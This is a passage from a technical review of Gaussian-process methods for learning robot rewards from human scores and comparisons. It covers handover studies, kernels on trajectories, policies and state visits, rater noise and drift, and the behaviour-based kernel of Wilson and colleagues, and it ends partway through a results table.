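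They ran the whole procedure five times. The average reward rose from 6.8 to about 8 on the ten-point scale. The learned controller turned more easily with the person's hand, with a rotational stiffness of 1.29 Nm/rad instead of 2.75. It also held the bottle until the person carried at least 0.8 of its weight, while the initial controller released it at half. When the person moved at 1 m/s, the arm became much softer in the vertical direction, which reduced the force on the person.

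These settings make sense, but the evidence for the reward model is thin. The figures of 6.8 and 8 are the Gaussian process's estimates of the reward, and Kupcsik and colleagues did not test its predictions on held-out answers. They also did not run the method with scores alone or comparisons alone, so the experiment cannot show that combining them helps. They used one object and describe their participants only as "a small number of people".

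People mostly gave scores to very good or very bad handovers, which is a good reason to accept both scores and comparisons. They could confidently score a handover that felt human or one where the robot failed to let go, and comparisons could rank the ones in between.

### A kernel on controllers

The kernel in the handover study compares handovers using eight numbers (the hand's speed and the seven settings). It does not use the recorded trajectory. In the terms introduced earlier, it is a kernel on policies with the context added.

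The model can predict a reward for any combination of speed and settings, so Kupcsik and colleagues sampled artificial combinations from the current policy and used their predicted rewards to update it without moving the robot.

However, the model cannot score an episode that another controller produced. In *Learning-based Dynamic Robot-to-Human Handover*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a robot on 1,000 recorded handovers between two people. These recordings have no value of ω, because a human arm has no stiffness setting like the controller's. The Gaussian process therefore has no input for its kernel, even if a recording shows a perfect handover. The same problem arises with a robot whose controller has different kinds of settings.

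The model also uses no measurements from the run itself, so a fumbled bottle counts only as noise. Yet the study's analysis found that people liked handovers with low forces and little jerk. When the person stood still, good handovers took 0.4 to 0.6 seconds, while disliked ones typically took 1 to 2 seconds. A model with a kernel on these measurements could score any handover, including one between two people.

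### Comparisons between trajectories

*Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) puts the kernel on trajectory features Ψ(τ), as Daniel and colleagues did, but uses only comparisons. In its driving simulation, the features are the distance to the other car, the speed, the heading and the distance to the nearest lane centre.

Comparisons leave the overall level of the reward undetermined, since adding 10 to every rating changes no preference. Bıyık and colleagues therefore pick an arbitrary reference point Ψ̄ in feature space and fix its reward at zero. Their kernel is

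k(τ, τ′) = exp(−θ‖Ψ(τ) − Ψ(τ′)‖²) − exp(−θ‖Ψ(τ) − Ψ̄‖² − θ‖Ψ(τ′) − Ψ̄‖²),

where θ sets how quickly similarity fades. The formula is the posterior covariance of an ordinary squared-exponential Gaussian process after a noise-free observation of 0 at Ψ̄, so it is a valid kernel. An episode at the reference point has variance 0, and one far from it has a variance close to 1.

Bıyık and colleagues argue that the reference adds no assumption, because any reward function can be shifted to be zero at Ψ̄ without changing a preference. This is true, but the way their kernel fixes the reward there does affect the prior. For one episode at the reference and another far away, the difference in reward has a prior variance of 2 under the ordinary kernel and 1 under the pinned kernel. The pinned prior therefore favors smaller differences between these two episodes than between two that are far from the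 reference and from each other. If q is the ordinary kernel and r is the reference, the kernel q(τ, τ′) − q(τ, r) − q(r, τ′) + q(r, r) also fixes the reward at the reference but leaves the prior on differences unchanged.

The robot chooses its questions by expected information. For a pair of episodes, this is the uncertainty about which one the person will choose, minus the uncertainty that would remain if the true rewards were known. The first part favours pairs whose outcome the model can't predict. The second part penalises pairs that are too close for the person to judge reliably. Let μ₁ and μ₂ be the predicted rewards, g the variance of the difference f₁ − f₂, and h(p) the entropy in bits of a yes-or-no answer with probability p. Then the information is approximately

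h(Φ((μ₁ − μ₂)/√(2σ² + g))) − √(c/(c + 2g)) exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)²/(c + 2g)), with c = 2πσ² ln 2.

With the table's prior and σ = 1, asking a person to compare two unrelated episodes with equal predictions gives about 0.54 bits of information. If their kernel value is 3, it gives 0.28 bits, and comparing an episode with itself gives none. Bıyık and colleagues print the formula with half this value of c, which looks like a mistake. If both rewards were already known exactly and differed by √2σ, the answer could carry no information, but the printed formula gives 0.23 bits.

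Bıyık and colleagues tested the method on the driving task and on a simulated robot that knocks a falling capsule into a basket, using simulated people whose true reward was either linear or quadratic in the features. When the reward was quadratic, the Gaussian process learned better than a linear model that also chose its own questions. When it was linear, the linear model learned faster, though the Gaussian process caught up. Informative questions worked better than random ones in both tasks, but they warn that this result depends on the test set. Random actions mostly produce episodes in which little happens, and if the test set is full of those, random questions can look just as good. They therefore tested on episodes spread evenly over the feature space.

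Ten people then taught a real robot a version of mini-golf. Each person privately gave eight targets different values from 2 to 9 and answered 15 comparisons for each method, plus 5 random ones for testing. Afterwards they rated, on a scale from 1 to 9, the shot that scored highest under each learned reward.

| Method | Test answers predicted correctly | Rating of the final shot |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, chosen questions | 0.74 | 6.9 |
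| Gaussian process, random questions | 0.62 | 5.1 |
| Linear reward, chosen questions | 0.62 | 3.4 |

The difference in accuracy is significant at the 5 per cent level, but it is only 37 correct answers out of 50 against 31. The final ratings differ more. The linear model did badly because a linear reward always has its maximum at the edge of the robot's range, and some targets were in the middle.

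The two features were the speed and angle of the shot, which were also the only things the robot controlled. So in the one experiment with people, this kernel on trajectories had the same input as a kernel on controllers. It could still be used to score a person's shot, because the speed and angle of that shot can be measured too.

A longer version, *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2023), adds a rule for cases where only the best trajectory matters. In simulation, the new rule came closest to the best trajectory after very few answers. The original rule took much longer to compute and could do better only after many answers. According to the 2020 paper, people still have to design Ψ, and using the raw trajectory as its own features is unrealistic because it has too many dimensions.

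### Noise, drift and coarse scales

Bıyık and colleagues chose comparisons partly because people find it hard to assign reward values. Whether this difficulty outweighs the extra information in a score depends on how noisy scores are. In the table's example, a score with β = 1 provides ½ log₂(1 + 4/1), or 1.16 bits, about its episode, about twice the 0.54 bits from the best comparison. The two provide equal information when the noise in a score has a standard deviation of about 1.9 points.

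Yu, Aronson and colleagues measured how consistently people rate the same clip in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”* (2023). They showed 90 online workers 200 three-second clips of a robot arm trying to press a button, and the second hundred clips repeated the first without notice. Half the workers rated each clip "good" or "bad", and the other half scored it from 0 to 10. Workers who chose "good" or "bad" repeated their own answer 76.3 per cent of the time. Those who gave scores repeated the exact number only 25.2 per cent of the time, but came within one point 58.2 per cent of the time and within two points 77.7 per cent of the time. If the errors were Gaussian, these rates would correspond to noise of roughly 1.1 to 1.5 points per score, which is below the break-even value. This estimate is rough, and each clip showed a single action, which may be easier or harder to score than a whole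 episode.

Drift in people's ratings is a worse problem than noise. For 41 of the 45 scorers, the average score in the second half differed from that in the first by more than half a point, and for 27 the change in scores was statistically significant. The change was also significant for 15 of the 45 people who answered "good" or "bad". The Gaussian process assumes that the errors in different ratings are independent, but a rater who becomes stricter lowers every later score. Because a robot's later episodes are also its better ones while it is learning, this can hide its progress.

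A comparison of two episodes watched one after the other is largely unaffected by shifts in the rater's standards between sessions, because the same shift applies to both. For scores, adding a constant to the covariance between any two ratings from the same session gives each session its own unknown offset. The model then needs some way to separate the offset from real change in the handovers, such as having the rater rescore a few old episodes in each session.

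Comparisons can also record the size of a preference without relying on a fixed scale. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021), people indicate on a nearly continuous scale how strongly they prefer one trajectory to another. In a Gaussian process, such an answer could count as a noisy measurement of fᵢ − fⱼ. The posterior would then stay exactly Gaussian, and an offset shared by both episodes would cancel.

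Coarse rating scales need a different likelihood. If the only options are bad, neutral and good, "good" covers a range of rewards, and the number 3 plus Gaussian noise describes it poorly. Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Gaussian Processes for Ordinal Regression*, instead match each rating to an interval between two cut-off points, into which the reward plus noise must fall. The model learns the cut-off points, so the ratings need not be evenly spaced, though the posterior again needs an approximation.

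Researchers disagree about whether rating or comparing takes less effort. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) describes comparisons as easier and faster than direct ratings, with less measurement error. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* cites a 2024 study in which people found rating less mentally demanding than choosing between robot behaviours. This may be partly because comparing requires watching two episodes per question instead of one, unless each episode is compared with the one before.

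### Recent work with numeric ratings

In *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) had a teacher score whole robot trajectories. Their method needed less feedback than methods based on comparisons, and they adapted the training so that unreliable scores did less harm.

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) is closest to the problem here, because people rated trajectories in two simulated robot tasks. It trains a reward function for single steps and adds up the step rewards to predict each trajectory's return, without using a Gaussian process. Each training update takes one trajectory from every rating class, ranks them by predicted return, and penalises the squared difference between rank and class. The ranking is smoothed so that training can follow its gradient.

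This loss uses only the order of the classes, so it avoids Gaussian-process regression's assumption of equal steps. The method can also split or merge classes during training, which suits raters whose standards shift. It learned better from people's ratings than an earlier rating-based method, although participants varied a great deal. Its theoretical guarantees assume that people sort trajectories into classes without error, which is hard to believe given the repeated clips of Yu and colleagues. The method provides no variance for its predictions, so it can't choose questions as Daniel and colleagues or Bıyık and colleagues do.

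*Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025) trains a reward predictor without a Gaussian process. It treats each rating as both a class and a number, and learns how much weight to give each view. The paper tests the method in six simulated environments and leaves path planning for robots such as drones to future work. In *Training People to Reward Robots* (2025), people moved a slider to reward a small robot arm, but they rated single actions rather than whole trajectories.

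*Learning Personalized Safety Interventions for Haptic Human-Robot Shared Control* (2026) uses a Gaussian process in studying how strongly a robot should push back on a person's hand. The user watches a replay and sets the preferred force at a few moments, and the Gaussian process fills in the moments between. Its kernel compares points in time within one run, so it does not measure how similar two runs are.

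## Similarity from the states an episode visits

The kernels for grasping and mini-golf compare episodes by a few features that people chose. A kernel can also follow from an assumption about how ratings arise. Suppose that each step of an episode earns a reward that depends only on the state at that step, and that the consistent rating is the sum of these rewards:

f(τ) = Σₜ r(sₜ).

Nobody knows the reward function r, so give it a Gaussian-process prior with mean zero and a kernel κ(s, s′) on single states. The symbol s can also stand for a state together with the agent's action there. Sums of jointly Gaussian variables are jointly Gaussian, so the ratings of whole episodes form a Gaussian process too. Its kernel is the covariance of two sums, which splits into one term for every pair of steps:

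k(τ, τ′) = Cov(Σₜ r(sₜ), Σᵤ r(s′ᵤ)) = Σₜ Σᵤ κ(sₜ, s′ᵤ).

This kernel is positive definite because it is a covariance, and the two episodes can have different lengths.

If there are finitely many states, the double sum depends only on how often each episode visits each state. If n(τ) is the vector of these counts and K_r is the matrix of κ values between states, then k(τ, τ′) = n(τ)ᵀK_r n(τ′). Counts are of little use with continuous states, because an agent almost never returns to exactly the same state. But κ is an inner product of features, κ(s, s′) = φ(s)ᵀφ(s′), so k is the inner product of the two episodes' summed features Σₜ φ(sₜ). Dividing an episode's sum by its number of steps gives its kernel mean embedding, which is the average feature vector of its states. A smooth κ makes two episodes similar if they pass near the same places, even if they have no state in common.

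### The two loops again

Let κ be 1 for equal corners and 0 otherwise. With the corners in the order (0,0), (1,0), (1,1), (0,1), the left and right loops both have visit counts (2, 1, 1, 1), and the paused loop has (2, 1, 2, 1). Dividing k(τ, τ′) by √(k(τ, τ) k(τ′, τ′)) gives every episode a prior variance of 1. The left and right loops then have a similarity of 7/7 = 1, and the left and paused loops have a similarity of 8/√70, or about 0.96.

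Ratings here are measured from the prior mean, in units of the prior standard deviation. If the expert rates the left loop +1 with noise variance 0.25, the model predicts 1/1.25 = 0.8 for the right loop, with variance 1 − 1/1.25 = 0.2. This prediction is confident but wrong, because the expert dislikes the right loop. The model predicts a slightly lower rating for the paused loop, which the expert likes.

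The designer can add information to the state, with these results:

| What counts as a state | Right loop: similarity, prediction (variance) | Paused loop: similarity, prediction (variance) |
|---|---|---|
| Corner | 1, 0.80 (0.20) | 0.96, 0.76 (0.27) |
| Corner and time step | 0.60, 0.48 (0.71) | 0.55, 0.44 (0.76) |
| Corner and next move | 0, 0 (1) | 0.89, 0.72 (0.36) |

Adding the time step to the state doesn't help much, because the pause delays the rest of the paused loop by one step. Adding the next move works better, because the two loops then have no states in common. The model therefore returns the prior mean and the full prior variance for the right loop.

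Counting moves still does not capture the full order of an episode. An agent that walks a left loop and then a right loop has the same counts of corners and moves as one that walks them in the opposite order, so the model must predict the same rating for both, even though a rater who cares most about how a run ends would rate them differently. Signature kernels, which a later section covers, can distinguish the left loop from the right loop using positions alone.

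### Sharing a rating among the steps

Because the model starts from step rewards, a rating of a whole episode also changes the estimates of those rewards. Let each row of a matrix N contain the counts of one rated episode, so that y = Nr plus noise of variance β. The ratings have covariance N K_r Nᵀ + βI, and their covariance with the step rewards is K_r Nᵀ. The argument that gave the prediction formulas earlier now gives a Gaussian posterior for r with

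mean K_r Nᵀ(N K_r Nᵀ + βI)⁻¹y

covariance K_r − K_r Nᵀ(N K_r Nᵀ + βI)⁻¹N K_r.

Novoseller, Wei and colleagues derive these formulas in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) to solve the credit assignment problem, working out which states and actions were responsible for a judgment of the whole episode. Summing the estimated step rewards of a new episode gives the same prediction as the episode kernel, because both come from the same model.

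In the loop example, each row of N is a count vector divided by its length, √7 for the left loop. After the rating of +1, the estimated reward is 0.60 for the start corner (0,0) and 0.30 for each of the others. The start corner's estimate is twice as large only because the agent was there twice. The variance of the loop's rating has fallen to 0.2, but the corner rewards remain very uncertain, with a variance of 0.54 for the start corner and 0.89 for each of the others. Their errors are negatively correlated, so if one corner is worse than estimated, the others are probably better. To separate the corners, the expert would have to rate episodes that visit them in different proportions.

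The regularised least squares of Efroni and colleagues gives the posterior mean when the step rewards are independent and have equal prior variance. With a smooth κ, a rating also changes the estimates for states that no rated episode visited. Lindner and colleagues show that the posterior over step rewards stays a Gaussian process for any answer that equals a weighted sum of step rewards plus Gaussian noise. Ratings of single states, clips and whole episodes all have this form. A comparison does too if the person reports the size of the difference, and they treat yes-or-no comparisons as an approximation to that.

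Step rewards are also useful for planning. An agent that knows or can learn how its actions change the state can compute the best policy for the estimated rewards, even if it has never tried that policy. Lindner and colleagues write a policy's expected return as the inner product of r with the policy's expected visits to each state. The posterior variance of the difference between two policies' expected returns is then vᵀΣv, where v is the difference in their expected visits and Σ is the posterior covariance of r. A Gaussian process on hand-written outcome features, like the one for the grasping robot, can't be used for planning without a way to predict the features of a policy's runs.

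This depends on the rating being a sum of step rewards. If the expert gives an episode a low rating because of a single crash near the end, the model attributes part of the low rating to every state in the episode. Later ratings correct this if other episodes visit the same states without crashing. But if the crash is bad only because of something that happened earlier, such as the robot picking up a glass, no table of step rewards will fit the ratings unless the state records whether the robot is holding the glass.

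### Dueling Posterior Sampling

Novoseller and colleagues used this kernel to learn from preferences, counting visits to state-action pairs as in the last row of the table above. In each round, their algorithm, Dueling Posterior Sampling, draws a reward function and a model of the environment from its posteriors and computes the best policy for that draw. It then repeats this to get a second policy. The agent runs both policies, and a user says which run was better. The draws vary more when the posteriors are wide, so the agent explores more when its uncertainty is greater.

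Because the user provides no ratings, Novoseller and colleagues label the preferred episode +½ and the other −½, and fit the Gaussian process to these labels as if they were noisy reward totals. An episode's label depends on which episode it was compared with. In one of their tasks, Mountain Car, a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, and it loses 1 point per step. A run that reaches the top in 100 steps gets −½ if the other run took 90 steps, while a run that takes 480 steps gets +½ if the other run failed after 500.

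The labels can also make the model too certain. If a user prefers the left loop to the right one and the model counts only corners, the two loops are identical inputs with the labels +½ and −½. With the noise of the earlier example, the model predicts 0 for both loops and its variance falls from 1 to 0.11. But if reward depends only on the counts, as the model assumes, comparing two episodes with the same counts can't be informative. The paper also tests two methods that avoid this error. One is Bayesian linear regression on the difference between the two count vectors. This difference is zero for the loops, so the comparison doesn't change the model's estimates. The other is a Gaussian process with a proper likelihood for preferences, similar to the one in the handover study. Novoseller and colleagues consider this likelihood better justified than their ±½ labels.

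They tested all three algorithms in simulation, with users who compared two runs by their hidden total rewards and made random errors. They ran each one 100 times per setting.

| Task | States | Actions | Steps per episode | Length-scale of κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim | 6 | 2 | 50 | 0 |
| Random environments | 10 | 5 | 50 | 0 |
| Mountain Car | 100 grid cells | 3 | up to 500 | 2 for position and velocity, 0 for action |

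Dueling Posterior Sampling clearly beat an earlier preference-based method in all three tasks and was competitive with an algorithm that received the true reward at every step. The choice among the three models made little difference, though the Gaussian processes were often the best. In RiverSwim, an easily found action earns a small reward, and the agent must keep choosing the other action to reach a large reward. Some noise in the preferences helped there, because the agent had more trouble abandoning the small reward when the preferences were almost free of error.

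These results give limited support to the sum-over-steps assumption, since the simulated users' preferences came from sums of step rewards. The experiments also provide little evidence about the choice of κ. In two of the tasks, the length-scale was 0, so κ gave no correlation between different state-action pairs, and the model learned each reward separately, as linear regression does. A rating of one state affected the estimates for its neighbours only in Mountain Car. Novoseller and colleagues also tuned the settings on nearly error-free preferences and measured the agent's reward, not how well the model predicted preferences.

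### Guarantees for continuous states

Novoseller and colleagues prove that the total regret, or shortfall in reward, of their algorithm eventually grows only with the square root of the number of steps. Their proof covers linear regression with finitely many states, but not the Gaussian processes. *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao, 2026) extends the theory to continuous states. A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. In a kernel-based MDP, the rewards and transition probabilities are smooth in a precise sense that κ defines.

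In each round, the agent runs two policies from the same start state and receives one label indicating which run is preferred. The probability of each label is a logistic function of the difference between the two runs' hidden total rewards. Kernel logistic regression then estimates r from the differences between the two runs' summed features, so the kernel between two comparisons is again a double sum over steps.

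The algorithm, called PROSTO, makes the agent explore by adding a random function to the estimated rewards. The function is drawn from a Gaussian process that varies most where the comparisons so far have been least informative. Its covariance is, up to a scale factor, the posterior covariance of the step rewards, with each comparison treated as a noisy measurement of the difference between two episodes' total rewards. A common alternative is to add a bonus for unfamiliar episodes, but the agent can't compute this in advance because it doesn't know which states it will reach.

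Pavlovic and colleagues prove that PROSTO's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average shortfall per round tends to zero. This holds for all kernels in the Matérn family, a widely used class whose parameter ν controls smoothness. They describe PROSTO as the first preference-based algorithm with this guarantee whose computing time is polynomial in the number of rounds.

The guaranteed rate is slow. For ν = 5/2 and a state and action with five dimensions in total, the bound on regret grows as the number of rounds to the power 11/12, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the bound on average regret per round would take 2¹² = 4,096 times as many rounds. The bound also contains a factor that reflects how little can be learned from a preference when one run is much better than the other. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this factor is about 22,000 for episodes of 10 steps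 and grows exponentially with episode length. The theorem shows that learning from one answer per round is possible, but a designer can't use it to decide how many answers to collect. The main text has no experiments that could help with that decision.

Pavlovic and colleagues regard preferences as strictly harder to learn from than numeric totals. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025) gives theory for feedback closer to ratings, in which a person assigns each whole episode one of several grades. Chatterji and colleagues had allowed only two grades. The 2025 paper assumes finite sets of states and actions, and it models the grades as categories rather than as numbers with Gaussian noise.

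### How length changes the prior

The sum kernel gives long episodes a larger prior variance. If κ is 1 for equal states and 0 otherwise, the total reward of a 100-step episode has variance 100 when the agent never visits a state twice. When the agent stays in one state throughout, all 100 rewards are the same unknown number, so the variance is 10,000. For any κ with κ(s, s) = 1 and no negative values, the variance lies between these extremes. Such a prior suits measured returns, which grow with length, but not ratings from a person who scores every episode from 0 to 10.

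Averaging the step rewards keeps the variance from growing with length. The kernel becomes the inner product of the mean embeddings, and the variances in the example fall to 0.01 and 1. The variance is now too small for the episode that never repeats a state. Before the expert has rated anything, the model predicts an average rating for this episode with almost no uncertainty, because 100 independent rewards tend to cancel out. The effect is weaker with a smooth κ, because neighbouring states have similar rewards. Dividing k(τ, τ′) by √(k(τ, τ) k(τ′, τ′)), as in the loop example, gives every episode the same variance. But the model then no longer treats a rating as a sum or an average of step rewards, so its step rewards are harder to interpret.

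Averaging also removes the effect of duration. In Mountain Car every step gives a reward of −1, so the average reward is −1 for every run, whether the car reaches the top in 90 steps or fails after 500. The sum kernel can represent the return with a reward of −1 in every state. If a rater cares about both where the agent went and how long it took, the designer can add a kernel on episode length to the averaged kernel.

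### Ratings that are not sums

Suppose a person wants a cleaning robot to divide its time equally between two rooms. The person might rate a run spent entirely in room A and a run spent entirely in room B both 2, and an equal split 9. Under the averaged model, the rating of the equal split must be the midpoint of the other two. With κ equal to 4 within a room and 0 between rooms, a prior mean of 5 and β = 1, the model predicts 4.4 for all three runs.

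A more flexible model compares the mean embeddings by their distance, which is called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For episodes of T and T′ steps, its square is

MMD²(τ, τ′) = (1/T²) ΣₜΣᵤ κ(sₜ, sᵤ) + (1/T′²) ΣₜΣᵤ κ(s′ₜ, s′ᵤ) − (2/TT′) ΣₜΣᵤ κ(sₜ, s′ᵤ).

This is also the prior variance of the difference between two ratings under the averaged model. A matrix of inner products between embeddings is therefore enough to compute every pairwise MMD, as *Gaussian Processes for Observational Dose-Response Inference* (2024) points out. The name MMD comes from another definition, which *Counterfactual Mean Embeddings* (2018) gives as the original one. In that definition, the MMD is the largest difference between two episodes' averages of the same function on states, among all functions up to a certain size in the space that κ defines.

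The kernel for nonlinear ratings is

k(τ, τ′) = θ₀² exp(−γ MMD²(τ, τ′)),

where θ₀² is the prior variance and γ > 0 controls how quickly similarity fades. MMD² is a squared distance between feature vectors, so by Schoenberg's theorem this kernel is valid for every γ. In the cleaning example, now with κ = 1 within a room, θ₀² = 4 and γ = 1, it predicts 3.6 for each one-room run and 6.7 for the equal split. The predictions remain closer to 5 than the ratings because there are only three ratings and the model allows for noise.

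With the exponential kernel, the rating is no longer a sum of step rewards, so the formulas for step rewards don't apply and the agent can't use them to plan. If the rater does add up step rewards, the exponential kernel will also need more ratings to learn this. The marginal likelihood can help choose between the two kernels, as a later section explains.

The exponential kernel still ignores the order of steps. If κ is characteristic, as Gaussian and Matérn kernels are, the MMD is zero only when every state makes up the same share of both episodes. The embedding, often called lossless, preserves only the distribution of states. The left and right loops have an MMD of zero, so the kernel treats them as the same episode, just as the sum kernel does with corners alone.

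Statisticians developed these kernels for distribution regression, where each input is a probability distribution known only through a sample. *Bayesian Approaches to Distribution Regression* (2017) assumes that the sampled points are independent and that the label depends only on the distribution they came from. Neither assumption fits an episode rating, because successive states depend on each other and the expert rates the recorded run, not the policy that produced it. Rating the run makes the problem easier in one respect, since the run's embedding can be computed exactly. If the label described the policy instead, a short episode would give only a rough estimate of the policy's embedding.

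Computation can be a problem with long episodes, since the double sums for 50 episodes of 1,000 steps need more than a billion evaluations of κ. If there are few states, using visit counts avoids this. For continuous states, *Scalable and Adaptive Distribution Regression via Random Features* (Wang, Liu and Ding, 2026) studies a common shortcut. It replaces φ(s) with a few hundred random features, such as cosines with random frequencies, whose inner products approximate κ. Averaging these features over an episode gives one short vector, and all later calculations use only these vectors. On 41 real datasets, none of rated episodes, the shortcut greatly reduced computation and had competitive accuracy. The paper uses kernel ridge regression, which gives the same predictions as the posterior mean of a Gaussian process but no variance.

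## Similarity from the probability of actions

A visitation kernel requires choosing κ, the similarity between single states. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2014), in *Using Trajectory Data to Improve Bayesian Optimization for Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this choice by comparing the policies that produced the episodes. Their behaviour-based kernel treats two policies as similar if they produce the same episodes with nearly the same probability.

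They use Bayesian optimisation to look for good policy parameters θ in as few runs as possible. Their Gaussian process models the expected return η(θ) of a policy, not human ratings of episodes, and they fit it to the average measured return of a few episodes run with each policy. Gaussian processes are the most popular model for this kind of search, according to *A survey on policy search algorithms for learning robot controllers* (2018).

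The usual kernel for this search compares policy parameters. In Mountain Car, Wilson and colleagues found that many of the policies tried with such a kernel produced similar action sequences from the start state, although the kernel treated them as unrelated. The search therefore wasted episodes on behaviour it had already tested.

### A bound on the difference in returns

The probability that policy θ produces the episode τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, …) is

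P(τ|θ) = P₀(s₀) Πₜ P(sₜ₊₁|sₜ, aₜ) π(aₜ|sₜ, θ),

where P₀ is the distribution of start states, P gives the transition probabilities of the environment, and π gives the policy's action probabilities. The expected return η(θ) is the integral of R(τ)P(τ|θ) over all episodes, where R(τ) is the return.

Write Pᵢ and Pⱼ for the episode distributions of two policies, and let Rmax be the largest absolute value that a return can have. Then

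|η(θᵢ) − η(θⱼ)| = |∫R(Pᵢ − Pⱼ)| ≤ Rmax ∫|Pᵢ − Pⱼ| ≤ Rmax √(2 KL(Pᵢ‖Pⱼ)).

The last step is Pinsker's inequality, which bounds the total difference between two distributions by their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The KL divergence changes if the two distributions swap places, but the integral of |Pᵢ − Pⱼ| does not. Wilson and colleagues therefore add the two directions to get a symmetric distance:

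D(θᵢ, θⱼ) = √KL(Pᵢ‖Pⱼ) + √KL(Pⱼ‖Pᵢ).

The theorem is then |η(θᵢ) − η(θⱼ)| ≤ √2 Rmax D(θᵢ, θⱼ), and the kernel is

K(θᵢ, θⱼ) = exp(−αD(θᵢ, θⱼ)).

They define Rmax as the largest return, but the proof requires the largest absolute value of the return. In Mountain Car every return is negative, so the largest return would give a meaningless bound.

The theorem guarantees that policies with a small D have nearly equal expected returns. It doesn't imply that policies with a large D have different returns, but the kernel treats their returns as unrelated. The integral of |Pᵢ − Pⱼ| can never exceed 2, so the bound gives no information once D reaches √2. At α = 1, any kernel value below 0.24 therefore corresponds to a distance at which the two returns could be identical or as far apart as any two returns can be. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose and can lead to excessive exploration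 when the kernel exaggerates differences.

### Estimating the distance from recorded episodes

The KL divergence seems to require the transition probabilities, which the agent doesn't know. But both policies act in the same environment, so the start and transition probabilities cancel in the ratio:

log(P(τ|θᵢ)/P(τ|θⱼ)) = Σₜ log(π(aₜ|sₜ, θᵢ)/π(aₜ|sₜ, θⱼ)).

Averaging this quantity over episodes from policy θᵢ estimates KL(Pᵢ‖Pⱼ). The estimate that Wilson and colleagues print is different:

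D̂(θᵢ, θⱼ) = Σ_{τ∈Tᵢ} log(P(τ|θᵢ)/P(τ|θⱼ)) + Σ_{τ∈Tⱼ} log(P(τ|θⱼ)/P(τ|θᵢ)),

where Tᵢ and Tⱼ are the episodes recorded with the two policies. The square roots are missing, and the formula sums over episodes instead of averaging. With ten episodes per policy, the estimated distance is about ten times as large as with one.

Dropping the square roots makes the sum smaller than D when both KL divergences are below 1, which raises the kernel value, and larger than D when both are above 1, which lowers it.

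Bayesian optimisation must also compare policies that the agent has not yet run. For a new policy θ∗, Wilson and colleagues reuse the episodes of a tested policy θⱼ and weight each one by w(τ) = P(τ|θ∗)/P(τ|θⱼ), which is a product of ratios of action probabilities. This technique is called importance sampling. The average of any quantity under θ∗ equals the average under θⱼ of the same quantity multiplied by w, which gives

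D̂(θ∗, θⱼ) = Σ_{τ∈Tⱼ} [w(τ) log w(τ) − log w(τ)].

In the square-walk example, policy A continues the left loop with probability 0.9 at every corner and steps in the other direction with probability 0.1. Policy B, its mirror image, has these probabilities reversed. Over four steps, the two KL divergences sum to 14.06. If A has run once and B never has, the importance-sampled estimate for B is below 8.8 in 99.6 per cent of cases. But in one case in 10,000, A happens to walk the right loop, and the estimate exceeds 57,000. The estimate is correct on average only because of these rare cases.

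Wilson and colleagues accept that the variance can be large and report that such errors did not harm performance in their experiments. Underestimating the distance to an untried policy makes the model too confident about it, so the search may skip a policy worth testing.

### How similarity shrinks with length

An episode's log-ratio is a sum over steps, so the KL divergence usually grows with the number of steps. Each step of the mirror-image policies adds 0.9 log 9 + 0.1 log(1/9) = 1.758, so over four steps the divergence is 7.03 in each direction. D is then 2√7.03 = 5.30, and at α = 1 the kernel value is 0.005. Over eight steps, the divergence is 14.06 and the kernel value is 0.0006.

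A near-zero value is reasonable for policies that prefer opposite directions. But much more similar policies also drift apart. Suppose policy C takes the left-loop step with probability 0.8 instead of 0.9:

| Steps per episode | A and its mirror image B | A and C | A and C, without the square roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.005 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| 8 | 0.0006 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 3 × 10⁻¹² | 0.018 | 0.0003 |

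With 100 steps, a measured return for A has almost no effect on the prediction for C, although both policies take the left-loop step most of the time. The two policies differ greatly in how likely they are to produce a given long episode, though a person watching them might not notice much difference.

If all episodes have the same length, a designer can compensate by reducing α. If lengths vary, the designer could divide each KL divergence by the expected number of steps. The mirror-image policies would then have a kernel value of 0.07 at every length. The theorem would no longer apply directly to this distance, but it is already vacuous for these policies after two steps.

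### Is the kernel valid?

Wilson and colleagues note that the KL divergence doesn't meet the requirements for a kernel. They present exp(−αD) as a valid alternative but don't prove that it is positive definite. Under Schoenberg's condition, exp(−αD) is positive definite for every α only if D is conditionally negative definite. D would then be a squared distance between feature vectors, so √D would have to satisfy the triangle inequality.

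The distance without square roots fails this test in very simple cases. Suppose that an episode is a single choice between two actions, and that three policies choose the first action with probabilities 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. At α = 1, which Wilson and colleagues used in all their experiments, the kernel values are 0.98 for the first and second policies, 0.81 for the second and third, and 0.63 for the first and third. Given the other two values, the last would have to be at least 0.67 for the Gram matrix to be positive semidefinite, so the matrix has a negative eigenvalue.

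Restoring the square roots does not solve the problem in general. For three policies with probabilities of 1/2, 1/10,000 and 1/10,000,000, the distances are 2.81 between the first two, 0.034 between the last two, and 3.55 between the outer pair. The square root of 3.55 is 1.88, but the other two square roots add up to only 1.86. The square roots therefore violate the triangle inequality, which makes the kernel invalid for some values of α. Such extreme probabilities may be rare in practice, so the kernel with square roots will probably cause problems less often than the one without them. Random errors in the estimated distances can also make a Gram matrix invalid.

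### Five simulated tasks

Wilson and colleagues tested the kernel on five standard control tasks. They chose each new policy by expected improvement, the average amount by which its return should exceed the best return so far. For the first four tasks, they averaged results over 40 runs of each algorithm. The ordinary kernel was the squared exponential on policy parameters. A model-free method does not learn to predict how the environment responds to actions.

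| Task | Policy parameters | Result with the behaviour-based kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 16 | Better than the ordinary kernel; the model-free methods without a Gaussian process did not improve within 200 episodes |
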